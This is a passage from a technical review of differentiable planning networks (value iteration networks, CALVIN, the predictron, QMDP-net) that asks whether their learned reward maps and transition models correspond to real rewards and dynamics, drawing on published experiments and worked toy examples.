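Because the network has separate weights for rewards and values, reversing the sign of every reward and of every weight in W_R leaves all the Q-values unchanged. Each reward passes through W_R before it reaches the maximum, so the two reversals cancel. In the corridor planner, by contrast, multiplying the rewards by a negative number would have made the maximum select the wrong branch.

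For example, the corridor's reward map could become (0, 0, 0, 0, −1), and the robot would still walk to E. Someone inspecting this map would conclude that the robot avoids E. An engineer who set the entry for E to 0 and the entry for A to 1 would make the robot avoid A.

Reversing the sign of the weights in the encoder's last filter reverses the sign of the reward map. When initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, as is usual, about half of all training runs should therefore produce a reversed map. Tamar and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each plotted a map with a positive value at the goal, but two networks are too few to test this prediction.

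W_R also affects the values of walls on the value map. In the example with one wall cell, if W_R picks out the reward of the cell the robot enters, the penalty lowers the Q-value of moving into the wall but not the value of being there. A robot inside the wall could step straight into the goal, so the wall has a value of 2, the same as an open cell next to the goal.

Now suppose W_R picks out the reward of the robot's current cell. The wall's value becomes −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, and an open cell next to the goal has a value of 1. A move that was worth Q before is now worth R(s) + 0.5Q. The term R(s) is the same for every move from a cell, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the final layer can cancel the factor of 0.5 by doubling its weights. The two networks have the same reward map and behave identically, but only one has high values inside walls.

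The action channels are also hard to interpret. Tamar and colleagues used ten channels for eight moves, and Wang and colleagues tried up to 150 for the older planners in mazes with only four moves. The final layer mixes the channels, so no channel has to correspond to a particular move, and one can't look up the weights for "north" as one would in a transition table.

### An audit in mazes

In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Shu Ishida and João Henriques list four differences between value iteration on a grid and the network's calculation.

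| | Exact value iteration | Value iteration network |
|---|---|---|
| Moves considered | Only those that are legal in the cell | All of them, including moves into obstacles |
| Reward | Can depend on the move | One number per cell, whatever the move |
| Transitions | The same probabilities for rewards and values | Separate weights for rewards and values |
| Variation across the map | Each cell can have its own transitions | The same weights in every cell |

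Rewards belong to cells, so the network can't directly penalise a particular step between two open cells. It has to penalise one of the cells, which also affects robots that enter it from other directions.

Ishida and Henriques then trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes and checked, for each position, whether every legal move scored higher than every illegal one. In 24.6% of positions, at least one illegal move scored at least as high as a legal one, which they call an unacceptably high chance of collisions for a real robot. The figure was 1.6% for CALVIN, the constrained planner they designed to replace it.

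That overstates what the check measures, because the robot takes only the highest-scoring move. An illegal move that scores above a legal step backwards doesn't change what the robot does if a step forwards scores higher still. Even exact values can fail the check. If the corridor robot could also try to move up into a wall, which would leave it in place, that illegal move would be worth 0.5 from C, while the legal move left would be worth only 0.25.

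Training did not require the network to rank collisions below other wrong steps either. The loss raises the score of the step on the shortest path and treats all other steps as wrong, whether they lead backwards or into a wall. So the 24.6% shows that the reward map had not made collisions the worst option everywhere, which still matters to anyone who wants to read its entries as obstacles.

The tasks also differ. Ishida and Henriques reproduced the near-perfect results in scattered-obstacle maps like those used in 2016. In their 15 × 15 mazes, with many branches and dead ends, the value iteration network reached the target in 75.6% of trials, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points across three training runs, and CALVIN in 99.0%. Lee and colleagues reported up to 96.6% for value iteration networks in mazes of the same size with eight-direction moves, but they trained on 25,000 mazes and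 their generator removed some of the walls at random. The audit may therefore be weak evidence about a network that solves nearly every map.

Ishida and Henriques judge the value iteration network most harshly on a harder task, in which the robot has an orientation and discovers the maze as it goes. In one run, the network got stuck after 57 steps, turning back and forth between two orientations. Some of its higher values were inside obstacles. They write that its reward map "does not offer a direct interpretation", because all actions and all orientations share it.

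This run is weak evidence about networks that have learned their task. Value iteration networks reached the target in only 11% of trials here, so the plotted map probably comes from a network that had not learned the task. High values inside obstacles are not necessarily a fault, as the example with one wall cell shows. The 2016 network also shared its map across all actions, yet that map was easy to read.

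### A separate part for walls

CALVIN has a separate part that estimates, for each cell and move, the probability A(s, a) that the move is possible. A second part, the motion model P(δ | a), gives the probability of each displacement δ when the move succeeds, and is the same everywhere. An illegal move leads to a failure state with a reward of R_F. The Q-value of an ordinary move is then

Q(s, a) = (1 − A(s, a)) · R_F + A(s, a) · Σ_δ P(δ | a) · [ R(a, δ) + γV(s + δ) ]

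The network calculates these rewards from its observations. When A is 0, the move is worth R_F and the values beyond the wall contribute nothing, so doubling the reward at the goal can no longer send the robot into the wall. CALVIN also has a "done" action, which the robot must choose at the target to succeed.

Ishida and Henriques trained CALVIN with three losses. The first, the main one, compares its Q-values with the expert's choice of move, as in a value iteration network. The second compares the motion model with the displacement that followed each expert move. The third compares the availability scores used to compute A with the expert's choice. They then removed the second and third losses one at a time in mazes where the robot can see only two cells ahead.

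| Losses used | Success |
|---|---|
| All three | 92.2% |
| Main loss and motion loss | 84.1% |
| Main loss and availability loss | 8.3% |

In the last row, the network still had a part for the motion model, with the right inputs and outputs, and was trained on the same expert paths. But no loss compared this part's output with real displacements, and the planner almost never worked, so structure alone was evidently not enough.

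These figures measure success but don't show what the motion model contained when it was trained without its loss. It might have taken on another part's function, or it might have failed to train. For robots with an orientation, Ishida and Henriques examined the models' contents and found that they "fail to learn correct motion kernels" without the additional loss. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, adds that availability could in theory be learned end to end but needed extra regularisation in practice.

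The motion loss grounds the motion model because displacements can be measured. The availability loss provides weaker grounding because it relies on the expert's choices. If the expert never takes a legal step backwards, those choices give the same evidence about that step as about a step into a wall.

Even CALVIN's rewards need some interpretation. Ishida and Henriques describe its rewards and values as fully interpretable, and when the target is in view, the highest reward is at the target. Before that, the map gives high rewards to unexplored cells, although exploring is only a means of finding the target. These rewards could be read as estimates of the chance that the target is there, but that does not explain why, in one example, the high rewards at unexplored cells belonged to a single orientation. Ishida and Henriques suggest that the robot loses little by turning, so the network can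 place the reward at one orientation and let the values spread from it. The map becomes more intuitive once they average over orientations.

Lee and colleagues built Hyper-VIN to give each cell its own transitions. It calculates the weights for each cell from the picture of the maze. Hyper-VIN can represent exact value iteration, so they hoped its performance would show whether such networks really compute values. But it trained badly. In mazes with four-direction moves, it found optimal paths from 75.1% of positions, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary network, and its results varied widely between runs.

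Wang and colleagues had more success with the same idea. They normalised the weights in each cell to be positive and sum to one, and added losses at intermediate rounds. In 35 × 35 mazes with shortest paths of 100 to 200 steps, their planner succeeded 99.99% of the time, while the original network never did. When they used one set of weights for the whole map instead, performance fell sharply. Without the normalisation, training failed on every task because the gradients exploded.

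So storing walls as penalties is a disadvantage on long paths, and an architecture with local transitions can avoid it. The new weights may still not be the true transitions, because the loss depends only on the expert's moves. Normalising the weights, as QMDP-net also does, doesn't guarantee that they are correct. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) criticises value iteration networks for planning without the environment's dynamics, and supplies the planner with those dynamics and a sparse reward. This ensures that the transitions are correct, but requires knowing them in advance.

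### A better planner without a reward at each step

Lee and colleagues also asked whether the network needs to resemble value iteration. Their gated path planning network replaces the weighted sum and maximum with a long short-term memory unit, whose learned gates control how much of its stored state it keeps or overwrites. In the version they tested, the encoder's output enters only at the start. Later rounds use only the previous round's results, so nothing corresponds to collecting a reward at each step.

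This network did better than the value iteration network in all three kinds of maze. The table gives the share of positions from which each network, using its best settings, found a path of optimal length in 15 × 15 mazes.

| Moves | Value iteration network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|
| Four directions | 93.9% | 99.2% |
| Eight directions | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Forward, turn left, turn right | 98.4% | 99.3% |

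Value iteration networks fell further behind when training data were scarce, which is when Lee and colleagues had expected the structure of value iteration to help most. With 10,000 training mazes and four-direction moves, they scored 90.3%, compared with 97.8% for the network without that structure. Lee and colleagues think the difficulty of training value iteration networks may have hidden any benefit of the structure. Either way, a network can find optimal paths without adding up rewards, so finding them doesn't prove that its reward part represents rewards.

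In the mazes where the robot has to turn, with 20 rounds, the value iteration network found optimal paths from 97.8% of positions, compared with 85.1% for exact value iteration. Lee and colleagues examined the network's weights and rewards but didn't find an explanation for its better performance.

One possible reason is that exact value iteration needs a round for every turn as well as every step forwards, so 20 rounds carry information about the goal across fewer cells. The network plans on a grid without orientations and leaves turning to its final layer, so the information can advance one cell every round. If this is the reason, the network's values would belong to cells, although the robot's true states combine a cell and an orientation. This would be hard to see in a plot of the reward map, which might look sensible.

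### Changing the map by hand

Plots can show that a reward map resembles the intended one, but not that its entries work as rewards. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has tested this by editing the map inside a trained network, keeping the input image the same, and recording where the robot goes.

The closest recent work is *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which studies an agent trained to maximise reward in a game. The experimenters slightly altered the agent's observations and recorded how its predicted value changed. They found, for example, that the value function had learned what the agent needs to collect a diamond. Because this test changes the input to the whole network, it can show what the output depends on, but not which internal part is responsible.

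*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) uses a reward map with a clearer meaning. Each entry is the model's predicted probability of a reward at one location, averaged over recent visits, so it can be checked against the rewards received there. Values spread only along transitions the agent has observed, with a fixed discount of 0.8, and a wall appears as a missing transition instead of a penalty.

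The plotted maps of a value iteration network lead to predictions that an experiment could test. If the entries work independently, swapping the goal's entry with an open cell's should send the robot to that cell. Giving a wall cell the same small negative number as open ground should make the robot try to drive through it. Tripling the goal's entry should leave routes unchanged if the wall penalties are much larger than they need to be, and otherwise send the robot into walls that lie on a shortcut. Tripling would have the same effect in a network whose map has reversed signs, but adding a positive number to mark a new goal there would create an obstacle.

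## The predictron: rewards and discounts with no outside referent

Silver and colleagues designed the predictron so that the steps of its internal calculation need not match anything that happens in the world. Its rewards belong to these steps, whereas each entry in a value iteration network's reward map belongs to a place and can be compared with what is there. The predictron's rewards and discounts are therefore even less constrained than those of the corridor planners.

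### How the predictron makes a prediction

The predictron models a Markov reward process, which is a Markov decision process without actions. Its task is to predict the return, the total discounted reward from the present state onwards.

An encoder turns the input into a hidden state. A block of layers called the core takes this state and outputs the next hidden state, a reward r, a discount γ and a weight λ. The core then runs on the new hidden state, and so on for up to 16 steps. A separate value part estimates how much reward is still to come from any hidden state.

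If the network stops after k steps and uses the value part's estimate v_k for the rest, it gets the k-step return:

g_k = r₁ + γ₁(r₂ + γ₂(… (r_k + γ_k v_k) …))

For k = 0, this is just v₀, the value part's estimate from the encoder's output. The network calculates the returns for every k from 0 to the last step K, and combines them in a weighted sum:

g_λ = w₀g₀ + w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K, where w_k = λ₀ · λ₁ · … · λ_(k−1) · (1 − λ_k)

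The last weight λ_K is always 0, so the shares w_k add up to 1. A λ near 0 gives most of the remaining share to the return at that step, and a λ near 1 leaves most of it for later steps. For example, with K = 2 and λ₀ = λ₁ = 0.5, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Training compares these numbers with returns from the environment. One loss sums the squared errors of all the k-step returns, and its gradient adjusts the encoder, the core's model and the value part. Another loss uses the error of the weighted sum to adjust the layers that produce λ. Neither loss compares an internal reward with a real reward, or an internal discount with a real discount. Silver and colleagues write that the internal steps have "no necessary connection" to time steps in the environment. They also divide each target by its standard deviation before training, so even the totals are not in the original reward units.

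### Many models for one return

Suppose the target is 2 and the network takes one internal step. All of these settings give a one-step return of exactly 2:

- a reward of 2 and a discount of 0, whatever the next value is;
- a reward of 0, a discount of 1 and a next value of 2;
- a reward of 0.5, a discount of 0.75 and a next value of 2.

As in the corridor, the starting weights and the optimiser determine which of them training reaches.

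Training on every k-step return adds a further requirement. If g₀, g₁ and g₂ all equal the target, then

v₀ = r₁ + γ₁v₁ and v₁ = r₂ + γ₂v₂

When γ₁ is 0, only the equation for v₀ has to hold, because nothing after the first step affects the output. The equations are Bellman equations inside the abstract model. They make the value part agree with the rewards and discounts without tying those rewards and discounts to anything outside the model.

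For example, a network with r₁ = 3, γ₁ = 0.5, r₂ = −4, γ₂ = 1 and v₂ = 2 has a two-step return of 3 + 0.5 × (−4 + 2) = 2. Training on every return would push its value part towards v₀ = 2 and v₁ = −2. Once it outputs these numbers, the loss is zero, and the odd rewards of 3 and −4 can remain unchanged.

Training from more starting points doesn't determine the internal rewards either. In the five-cell corridor, the robot always moves right, each move that ends in E gives a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.5, so the true values of the cells are 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 2. The table shows the internal rewards of four predictrons whose value parts all output these true values. Each entry is the reward for an internal step that begins in that cell.

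| One internal step covers | Internal discount | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One move | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two moves | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every k-step return from every cell is exactly right in all four networks. In the one with a discount of 1, for instance, the two-step return from B is −0.5 − 1 + 2 = 0.5. That network's reward part outputs penalties on the way to E and nothing for arriving there.

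The predictron with two-move steps isn't wrong, although its largest reward is bigger than any real one. Its 1.5 is the total for two moves, 1 + 0.5 × 1. Precup and Sutton, in *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning*, give the theory of such models. They take a policy's value function v as given and call a model valid if

v = g + Pv

where g is the reward collected during a step of any length, and P combines the discount with the probabilities of where the step ends. Repeated multiplication by P must also shrink to zero. A model that looks n moves ahead is valid, and chaining or averaging valid models produces more of them. One value function therefore has many valid models.

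The network with a discount of 0 is valid too, because one step of its model in effect covers the infinite future. The network with a discount of 1 fails the condition on P, so running its model indefinitely would not recover the values. A predictron can still use it because the calculation stops after a fixed number of steps and adds the value part's estimate.

### More predictions bring more unknowns

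Silver and colleagues trained one predictron to make 280 predictions at once, and a theorem might seem to imply that this is enough to determine the model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. Their theorem is that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of models equivalent to the true one until only the true model is left.

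They also calculate how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. For a process with five states and no choices, each independent function lowers their upper bound on the number of free dimensions in the transition model by five. With five such functions, the bound is zero, so the transitions are fully determined.

The rewards in the predictron are not known. Each extra prediction has its own internal reward and discount at every step, so it adds unknowns as well as equations. The predictions share a hidden state, which has to carry information relevant to all of them, but this doesn't determine how each prediction is divided among its reward, discount and value.

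The learned transitions may also be deterministic when the real ones are random. The core in these experiments is deterministic, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that deterministic models can be enough to predict accurate values even in a random environment.

### Training the returns that count

Silver and colleagues also tried weighting the loss for each k-step return by w_k, that return's share of the final prediction, so that returns with little effect on the output would have little effect on training. They call this usage weighting.

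Suppose λ₀ is 1 for some input, so v₀ has no share in the prediction. The value part could output 10 when the target is 2, and the loss would still be zero as long as every return with a positive share equalled 2. The Bellman equation for the first internal step would no longer have to hold. A return with a small but positive share still has to be exact for the loss to reach zero, but reducing its error lowers the loss only slightly, so a network that can't fit everything may fit that return poorly.

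In versions without the λ layers, the output is simply the last return, so usage weighting trains only that return. The example with rewards of 3 and −4 then fits no matter what the value part outputs for v₀ and v₁. The intermediate values are now as unconstrained as the rewards and discounts, so they need not represent the reward still to come, even within the abstract model.

### Mazes and pool

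The maze experiments used random 20 × 20 grids in which about 30% of the cells were walls. The network took the whole maze as input and predicted, for each of the 20 cells on the diagonal, whether an open path connected that cell to the bottom-right corner.

The pool experiments used a simulated table with four balls and four pockets. The network received five small video frames and predicted 14 kinds of event for each ball, such as hitting another ball, hitting the edge of the table or entering a particular pocket. Each occurrence counted as a reward of 1, and the network predicted the discounted total for each of five discounts (0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.98 and 1). It made 14 × 4 × 5 = 280 predictions in total.

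To test whether the reward and discount parts were useful, Silver and colleagues compared the full design with one in which every internal reward was 0 and every discount was 1. In that version g_k equals v_k, so the value part has to produce the whole prediction, although the core can still transform the hidden state. Learning the rewards and discounts greatly improved the predictions. Adding the λ weights also helped, especially in pool. The most accurate version added usage weighting, so that training enforced the internal Bellman equations only where the network used them.

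The maze task is evidence that learned rewards and discounts can help without representing real ones. Its targets are yes-or-no facts about a picture, with no sequence of events, no rewards along the way and no real discount to learn.

Silver and colleagues suggest that an internal model could learn to emulate a search such as flood fill, which spreads from one cell through all the open cells connected to it. Each internal step would then be a step of the search. Another possible reason for the improvement is that internal rewards add directly to the output, which gives the gradient a short path to every step of the core.

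The predictron also made better predictions than ordinary deep networks of the same depth, whether or not those networks had skip connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). Extra parameters don't explain this, because a predictron with about 1.3 million parameters did better than an ordinary network with about 4.9 million.

Silver and colleagues also used the predictions to choose shots. For each layout of the balls, they considered 256 ways to strike the white ball, from 128 angles and two speeds. For each shot, they added up the predictions for pocketing the coloured balls at discounts of 0.98 and 1, then simulated the shot with the highest sum. Shots chosen with the predictron pocketed 27 coloured balls in 50 episodes, compared with 10 for shots chosen the same way with an equally deep convolutional network.

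The search over shots took place outside the network and used only its final predictions, so a predictron with different internal rewards but the same final predictions would have led to the same shots.

### What consistency can correct

The predictron's k-step returns should all equal the true value, so they should also equal one another. The consistency update trains for this agreement by holding the weighted sum g_λ fixed and moving each k-step return towards it. This requires no measured return, so the update can use unlabelled mazes. Silver and colleagues ran 0, 1 or 9 consistency updates for every update on labelled mazes, and the predictions improved with each increase.

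The update can correct a network whose returns disagree. If v₀ is 10 and the weighted sum is close to 2, it lowers v₀, even on an unlabelled maze. But in all four corridor predictrons the returns already agree, so the update changes nothing and can't select the one with the real rewards. It also changes nothing in a network whose returns all equal 5 when the true value is 2.

Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues studied this kind of training more closely in *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021). Three of them, including David Silver, had also co-written the predictron paper. They write that self-consistency is "*not* all you need", because a model also has to learn from the real environment. For example, a model with zero reward and zero value everywhere satisfies its own Bellman equation.

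They compared several forms of the update on Atari games and the puzzle game Sokoban, always alongside training on real experience. One form adjusted both sides of the Bellman equation to bring them together. It performed poorly, and they suspect the model drifted towards trivial solutions. Another held the target side fixed and adjusted only the estimate, which made learning more efficient in all but one environment.

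The predictron's update also holds its target fixed, which gives it some protection against such drift. But it adjusts whole k-step returns, so it changes internal rewards and discounts as well as values. The successful update in Farquhar and colleagues' study never changes the reward part, which instead learns from rewards the agent has received.

Farquhar and colleagues also added noise to the initial reward model in small random decision processes and measured the error in the learned values. As the noise increased, this error grew faster for the self-consistent learner than for Dyna, an older method that adjusts the values to fit the model but never the model to fit the values. They explain this by errors passing from the rewards into the transitions, and from there into the values. They measured only the errors in the values, so the route through the transitions is an inference. Real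 rewards kept correcting the reward model throughout their experiment. A predictron has no such correction, so an error that moves from one part to another can stay there if the returns are correct.

### Thinking depth

Silver and colleagues did examine one aspect of what happens inside trained predictrons. They measured how many internal steps each pool prediction effectively used, and called this its "thinking depth". Starting from d_K = 0 at the last step, they worked backwards with

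d_k = λ_k(1 + γ_k d_(k+1))

and took d₀ as the depth. A prediction that relies entirely on v₀ has a depth of 0. If all 16 steps count equally, the depth is 16. The network runs every step in either case, so depth describes how much the later steps contribute to the answer, not how much computing the network does.

Depth varied with the kind of prediction and with the input. For four kinds of prediction, depth was correlated with the real discount, with predictions further into the future relying more on later internal steps. When Silver and colleagues made all the predictions share a single λ at each step, accuracy fell, so the separate depths were useful.

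The correlation may mean that internal discounts resemble real ones, since a larger γ increases the depth. But a larger λ also increases it, and a network might learn a larger λ because distant events are harder to predict and need more layers of processing. A single number that combines γ and λ can't distinguish these explanations.

Despite the correlation, an internal step may not correspond to a single moment in time. A pool sequence can last up to 151 frames, while the network has 16 internal steps. With a real discount of 1, the target includes events up to the end of the sequence, so either some steps cover many frames or the value part predicts much of the total without any steps.

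In the corridor predictrons, depth is only loosely tied to the prediction. If they take 16 steps and every λ before the last is 1, their depths are as follows.

| One internal step covers | Internal discount | Thinking depth |
|---|---|---|
| One move | 0.5 | 2 |
| One move | 0 | 1 |
| One move | 1 | 16 |
| Two moves | 0.25 | 1.33 |

All four make identical predictions. Setting λ₀ to 0 would reduce every depth to 0 without changing the predictions, because all the k-step returns are equal.

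The pool task allows a more direct test. The network predicts each event with five real discounts, and the real events are the same for all five. In a grounded model, the five predictions would therefore share one sequence of rewards, apart from known scale factors, and differ only in their discounts. One could check this by plotting the internal rewards side by side. Thinking depth can't be used for this check because its formula contains no rewards.

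### An abstract model by design

Silver and colleagues write that the predictron's model "need not correspond to the real environment in any human understandable fashion", provided that it predicts outcomes accurately, so its rewards and discounts need not match real ones. They also write that the model can have the "semantics" of a traditional reinforcement-learning model. This is reasonable if "semantics" refers to the parts' roles in calculating the return, where rewards are added and discounts are multipliers.

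They wanted this freedom so that a model for a game could track where the enemies are and ignore their shapes and colours, or jump to the end of a corridor in one internal step. Precup and Sutton show how much long steps can help in a grid of four rooms. A planner that uses only single moves spreads values by one cell per round, so after six rounds it has values only for cells within six moves of the goal. If the planner also has models of walking from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways, it finds the best policy for every cell in the same six rounds.

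Those models were still grounded in experience, however. The agent learned them from a random walk of a million steps, and each one predicts the reward collected on the way to a doorway and where the walk ends, which anyone could check against new walks. A model can therefore take long steps and still predict real rewards, but the predictron's training also drops the requirement that predicted rewards match real ones.

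Good decisions don't require that connection. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves that any model that gives the correct value for every policy leads to an optimal policy. Many such models generally exist, and they can assign arbitrary dynamics to irrelevant features such as the background of an image.

The choice among them matters when someone changes the rewards. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the return from C would be if entering E were worth 2 instead of 1. The right answer is 2. To find it, the engineer doubles the internal rewards for steps that begin in D and E. After 16 steps, the predictron with single moves and a discount of 0.5 gives 2, to within a rounding error. The predictrons with discounts of 0 and 1 still give 1, as they did before the edit.

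The predictron with two-move steps gives 1.5, because its step from C already includes entering E and the engineer has not changed that step's reward. Doubling that reward too gives the right answer, but the engineer would have to know that a step covers two moves, and a trained predictron has no record of what its steps cover.

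## QMDP-net: wrong models that plan better

In the corridor and the predictron, training could miss the intended rewards only because other rewards fitted equally well. But when the planning algorithm is an approximation, the true model can lead to worse decisions than a false one. Training on good decisions then pushes the network away from the true model. This can happen in QMDP-net, a planner for robots that don't know exactly where they are.

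### Planning from a belief

A robot with a map but no position sensor has to infer its position from what it senses nearby, and many places look alike. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability b(s) for each state s it might be in. After it takes action a and receives observation o, a Bayesian filter updates the belief in two steps:

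b′(s′) = Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

b_new(s′) ∝ Z(s′, o) · b′(s′)

The first step uses the transition probabilities T to update the belief for the robot's action. The second multiplies each state's probability by Z, the probability of observing o in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one.

An ideal planner would also consider how each action changes the belief, since a detour can be worthwhile if it shows the robot where it is. This is usually too expensive to compute exactly. QMDP, an approximation from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), finds the Q-values as if the robot could see its state, then averages them using the belief:

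q(a) = Σ_s b(s) · Q(s, a)

QMDP in effect assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) describes QMDP as efficient but warns that it "can introduce substantial bias".

A corridor of three cells shows the problem. The goal is in the middle, and the robot is equally likely to be at either end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, bumping into an end wall gives −1, and staying put gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

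| Action | Value at the left end | Value at the right end | QMDP's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Right | 1 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| Stay | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

QMDP chooses to stay because it assumes that the robot will know its position one step later. But staying reveals nothing, so the robot stays forever and gets no reward. The true value of moving in either direction is 0.45, because if the robot doesn't reach the goal, it then knows which end it is at.

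If the planner's model has a false reward of −0.5 for staying, that action is worth only 0.4, so the robot moves and behaves optimally. Potential-based shaping could not do this, because it lowers the averages for all three actions by the same amount.

### A filter and a planner in one network

*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) combines a filter and a QMDP planner in one network. The network receives a picture of the obstacles, the goal and the robot's initial belief, and then an action and an observation at each step. The filter updates the belief using a convolution for the transitions and a small network for the observation probabilities. In the planner, an encoder produces a reward for every cell and action, and K rounds of value iteration turn these rewards into Q-values. The network averages the Q-values, weighted by the belief, and a final layer converts the averages into action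 probabilities.

QMDP-net learns by imitating an expert, as the value iteration network did on obstacle maps. Training never uses the true rewards, the robot's true positions, or any true belief except the initial one.

Karkus and colleagues force each set of transition weights to be positive and sum to one, so unlike in a value iteration network, the weights can't be negative or absorb part of the discount. Rewards also enter the Bellman equation directly, so reversing their sign would change the plan. But weights that put all the probability on the wrong cell still form a valid distribution. The weights are also the same in every cell, so walls again have to be represented elsewhere, mainly as penalties in the rewards.

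### The same algorithm with the true model

For most tasks, Karkus and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 random environments, with five expert runs in each, and tested it on 500 new ones. The experts were QMDP planners that used the true model. The table shows how often each method completed the task. The last column is for a convolutional network with a long short-term memory and no built-in planner.

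| Task | QMDP with the true model | QMDP-net | Network without a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 × 18 grid, reliable moves | 99.0% | 99.0% | 57.8% |
| 18 × 18 grid, unreliable moves | 98.1% | 98.8% | 41.4% |
| 29 × 29 maze, reliable moves | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.2% |
| 19 × 19 maze, unreliable moves | 63.1% | 93.9% | 19.2% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| Grasping an object by touch | 98.3% | 99.6% | 92.8% |

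QMDP-net has a large advantage only where QMDP does badly. Karkus and colleagues attribute this to the network learning an "incorrect" but useful model, which compensates for the planner's approximation.

The other mazes support this explanation better than Hallway2 does. Hallway2 is a small, noisy maze designed to expose QMDP's weakness, but the network without a planner did almost as well there as QMDP-net. Even a basic recurrent network succeeded 68.0% of the time. Copying successful runs was evidently enough to beat QMDP on this task, so we can infer little from the result about the learned rewards and transitions.

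Karkus and colleagues also changed the true model by hand, with no network or expert involved. In the 29 × 29 maze, they multiplied the penalty for staying by 50 and the penalty for turning right by 10. Planning with these false rewards raised QMDP's success rate from 63.2% to 93.0% and its average total true reward from 1.09 to 4.96. Multiplying only the penalty for staying, by 20, raised success to just 65.0%, so the asymmetry between left and right turns probably mattered too.

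The original planner failed for much the same reason as in the three-cell corridor. Turning left looked good from some of the robot's possible positions and bad from others, and the reverse was true of turning right. On average, both looked worse than staying, so the robot got stuck. This experiment shows that a false model can make QMDP plan better, but it doesn't show that training finds such a model.

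### The missing failures

The expert in these experiments was QMDP itself. QMDP-net could outperform it because Karkus and colleagues trained the network only on runs in which the expert reached the goal. When they also trained on the failed runs, the network did no better than QMDP, "as one would expect". One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers had been "somewhat suspicious" that using QMDP as the expert might give the network an unfair advantage.

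Discarding the failed runs could teach the network to avoid staying put. In the maze with reliable moves and sensors, if a robot stays put after it has sensed its surroundings, its belief doesn't change, so QMDP chooses to stay again, and the run fails. The successful runs should therefore contain hardly any decisions to stay, and a network that imitates them can learn a low value for staying in general. Including the failed runs would add long sequences of staying to the training data.

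This complicates the claim that the network needed a false model. Every action in the successful runs was one QMDP chose under the true model, so the true model would have reproduced them all if the network could represent it, and no false model could have fit the data better. The data left out the situations in which QMDP fails with the true model, and the network learned to act better in them.

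### Experts that plan better than the network

A later study, *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019), used runs from a better expert, SARSOP, a near-optimal planner that takes future uncertainty into account. The robot had to navigate 19 × 19 mazes, sensing only the three squares in front of it. The study trained some models separately to match the robot's recorded movements, observations and rewards, and others jointly to reproduce the expert's actions.

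| Planner | Training of the models | Success | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | Separate | 100% | 11.97 |
| QMDP | Separate | 63.8% | 4.27 |
| QMDP | Joint | 99.6% | 11.85 |

SARSOP planned almost perfectly with the separately trained models, so they must have been accurate, but QMDP often got stuck when it used them. The jointly trained network used the QMDP approximation too, but it had learned a large penalty for staying in place, which the true task doesn't have. Its transition model was also wrong in ways that broke the symmetry between actions, which helped the robot gather information and stopped it moving back and forth.

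Here the true model fits the demonstrations worse than some false models do, because an expert that plans properly makes moves that QMDP would not choose with the true model. More demonstrations of the same kind would add to the evidence against it. As in the earlier cases, different models can still fit equally well, but now the tied models are all false. In the three-cell corridor, for example, any penalty above 0.45 for staying leads to the same moves.

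The remedies also differ. If the true model performs no better than some others, extra measurements can single it out without making the planner worse. But if the planner needs a false model to plan well, forcing the rewards and transitions to be correct could bring back the failures unless the planning algorithm also improves.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, had shown the same effect by searching for rewards directly. Their simulated bird looked for worms in three short corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. It planned as if what it could see were the whole state. Rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about 0.00001 worms per step, while a bird moving at random ate 0.006. The best rewards they found gave most of the weight to taking actions the bird had not taken recently, and with these it ate 0.0745 per step. A bird that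 kept track of where worms might be when planning ate 0.1153.

Anyone who read these rewards as the designer's goal would conclude that the bird was mainly meant to avoid repeating itself. The 2019 network's large penalty for staying could mislead readers in the same way.

Such corrections can also fail when someone edits the other rewards. Suppose an engineer wants the robot in the three-cell corridor to be more careful and changes the reward for hitting a wall from −1 to −1.5. Moving is now worth 0.2, which is still better than staying for ever, so the robot should move. But the planner with the false reward of −0.5 still computes a value of 0.4 for staying, so the robot gets stuck again, because the false reward makes up for the planner's error only when the wall penalty is small enough.

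### Two models of the same movements

The filter and the planner in QMDP-net both use a model of where actions lead, but each has its own transition weights. Karkus and colleagues found that forcing the two sets of weights to be equal could make the policy worse. They suggest that with separate weights, each part can learn an approximation that suits it.

The QMDP-net paper plots the parts of a network trained on the 18 × 18 grid with unreliable moves. The two transition models had learned different probabilities. The planner's probabilities for a given action also didn't match those of the robot's action with the same number. This is partly because the final layer mixes the planner's actions, as in a value iteration network, so their numbers need not correspond to the robot's.

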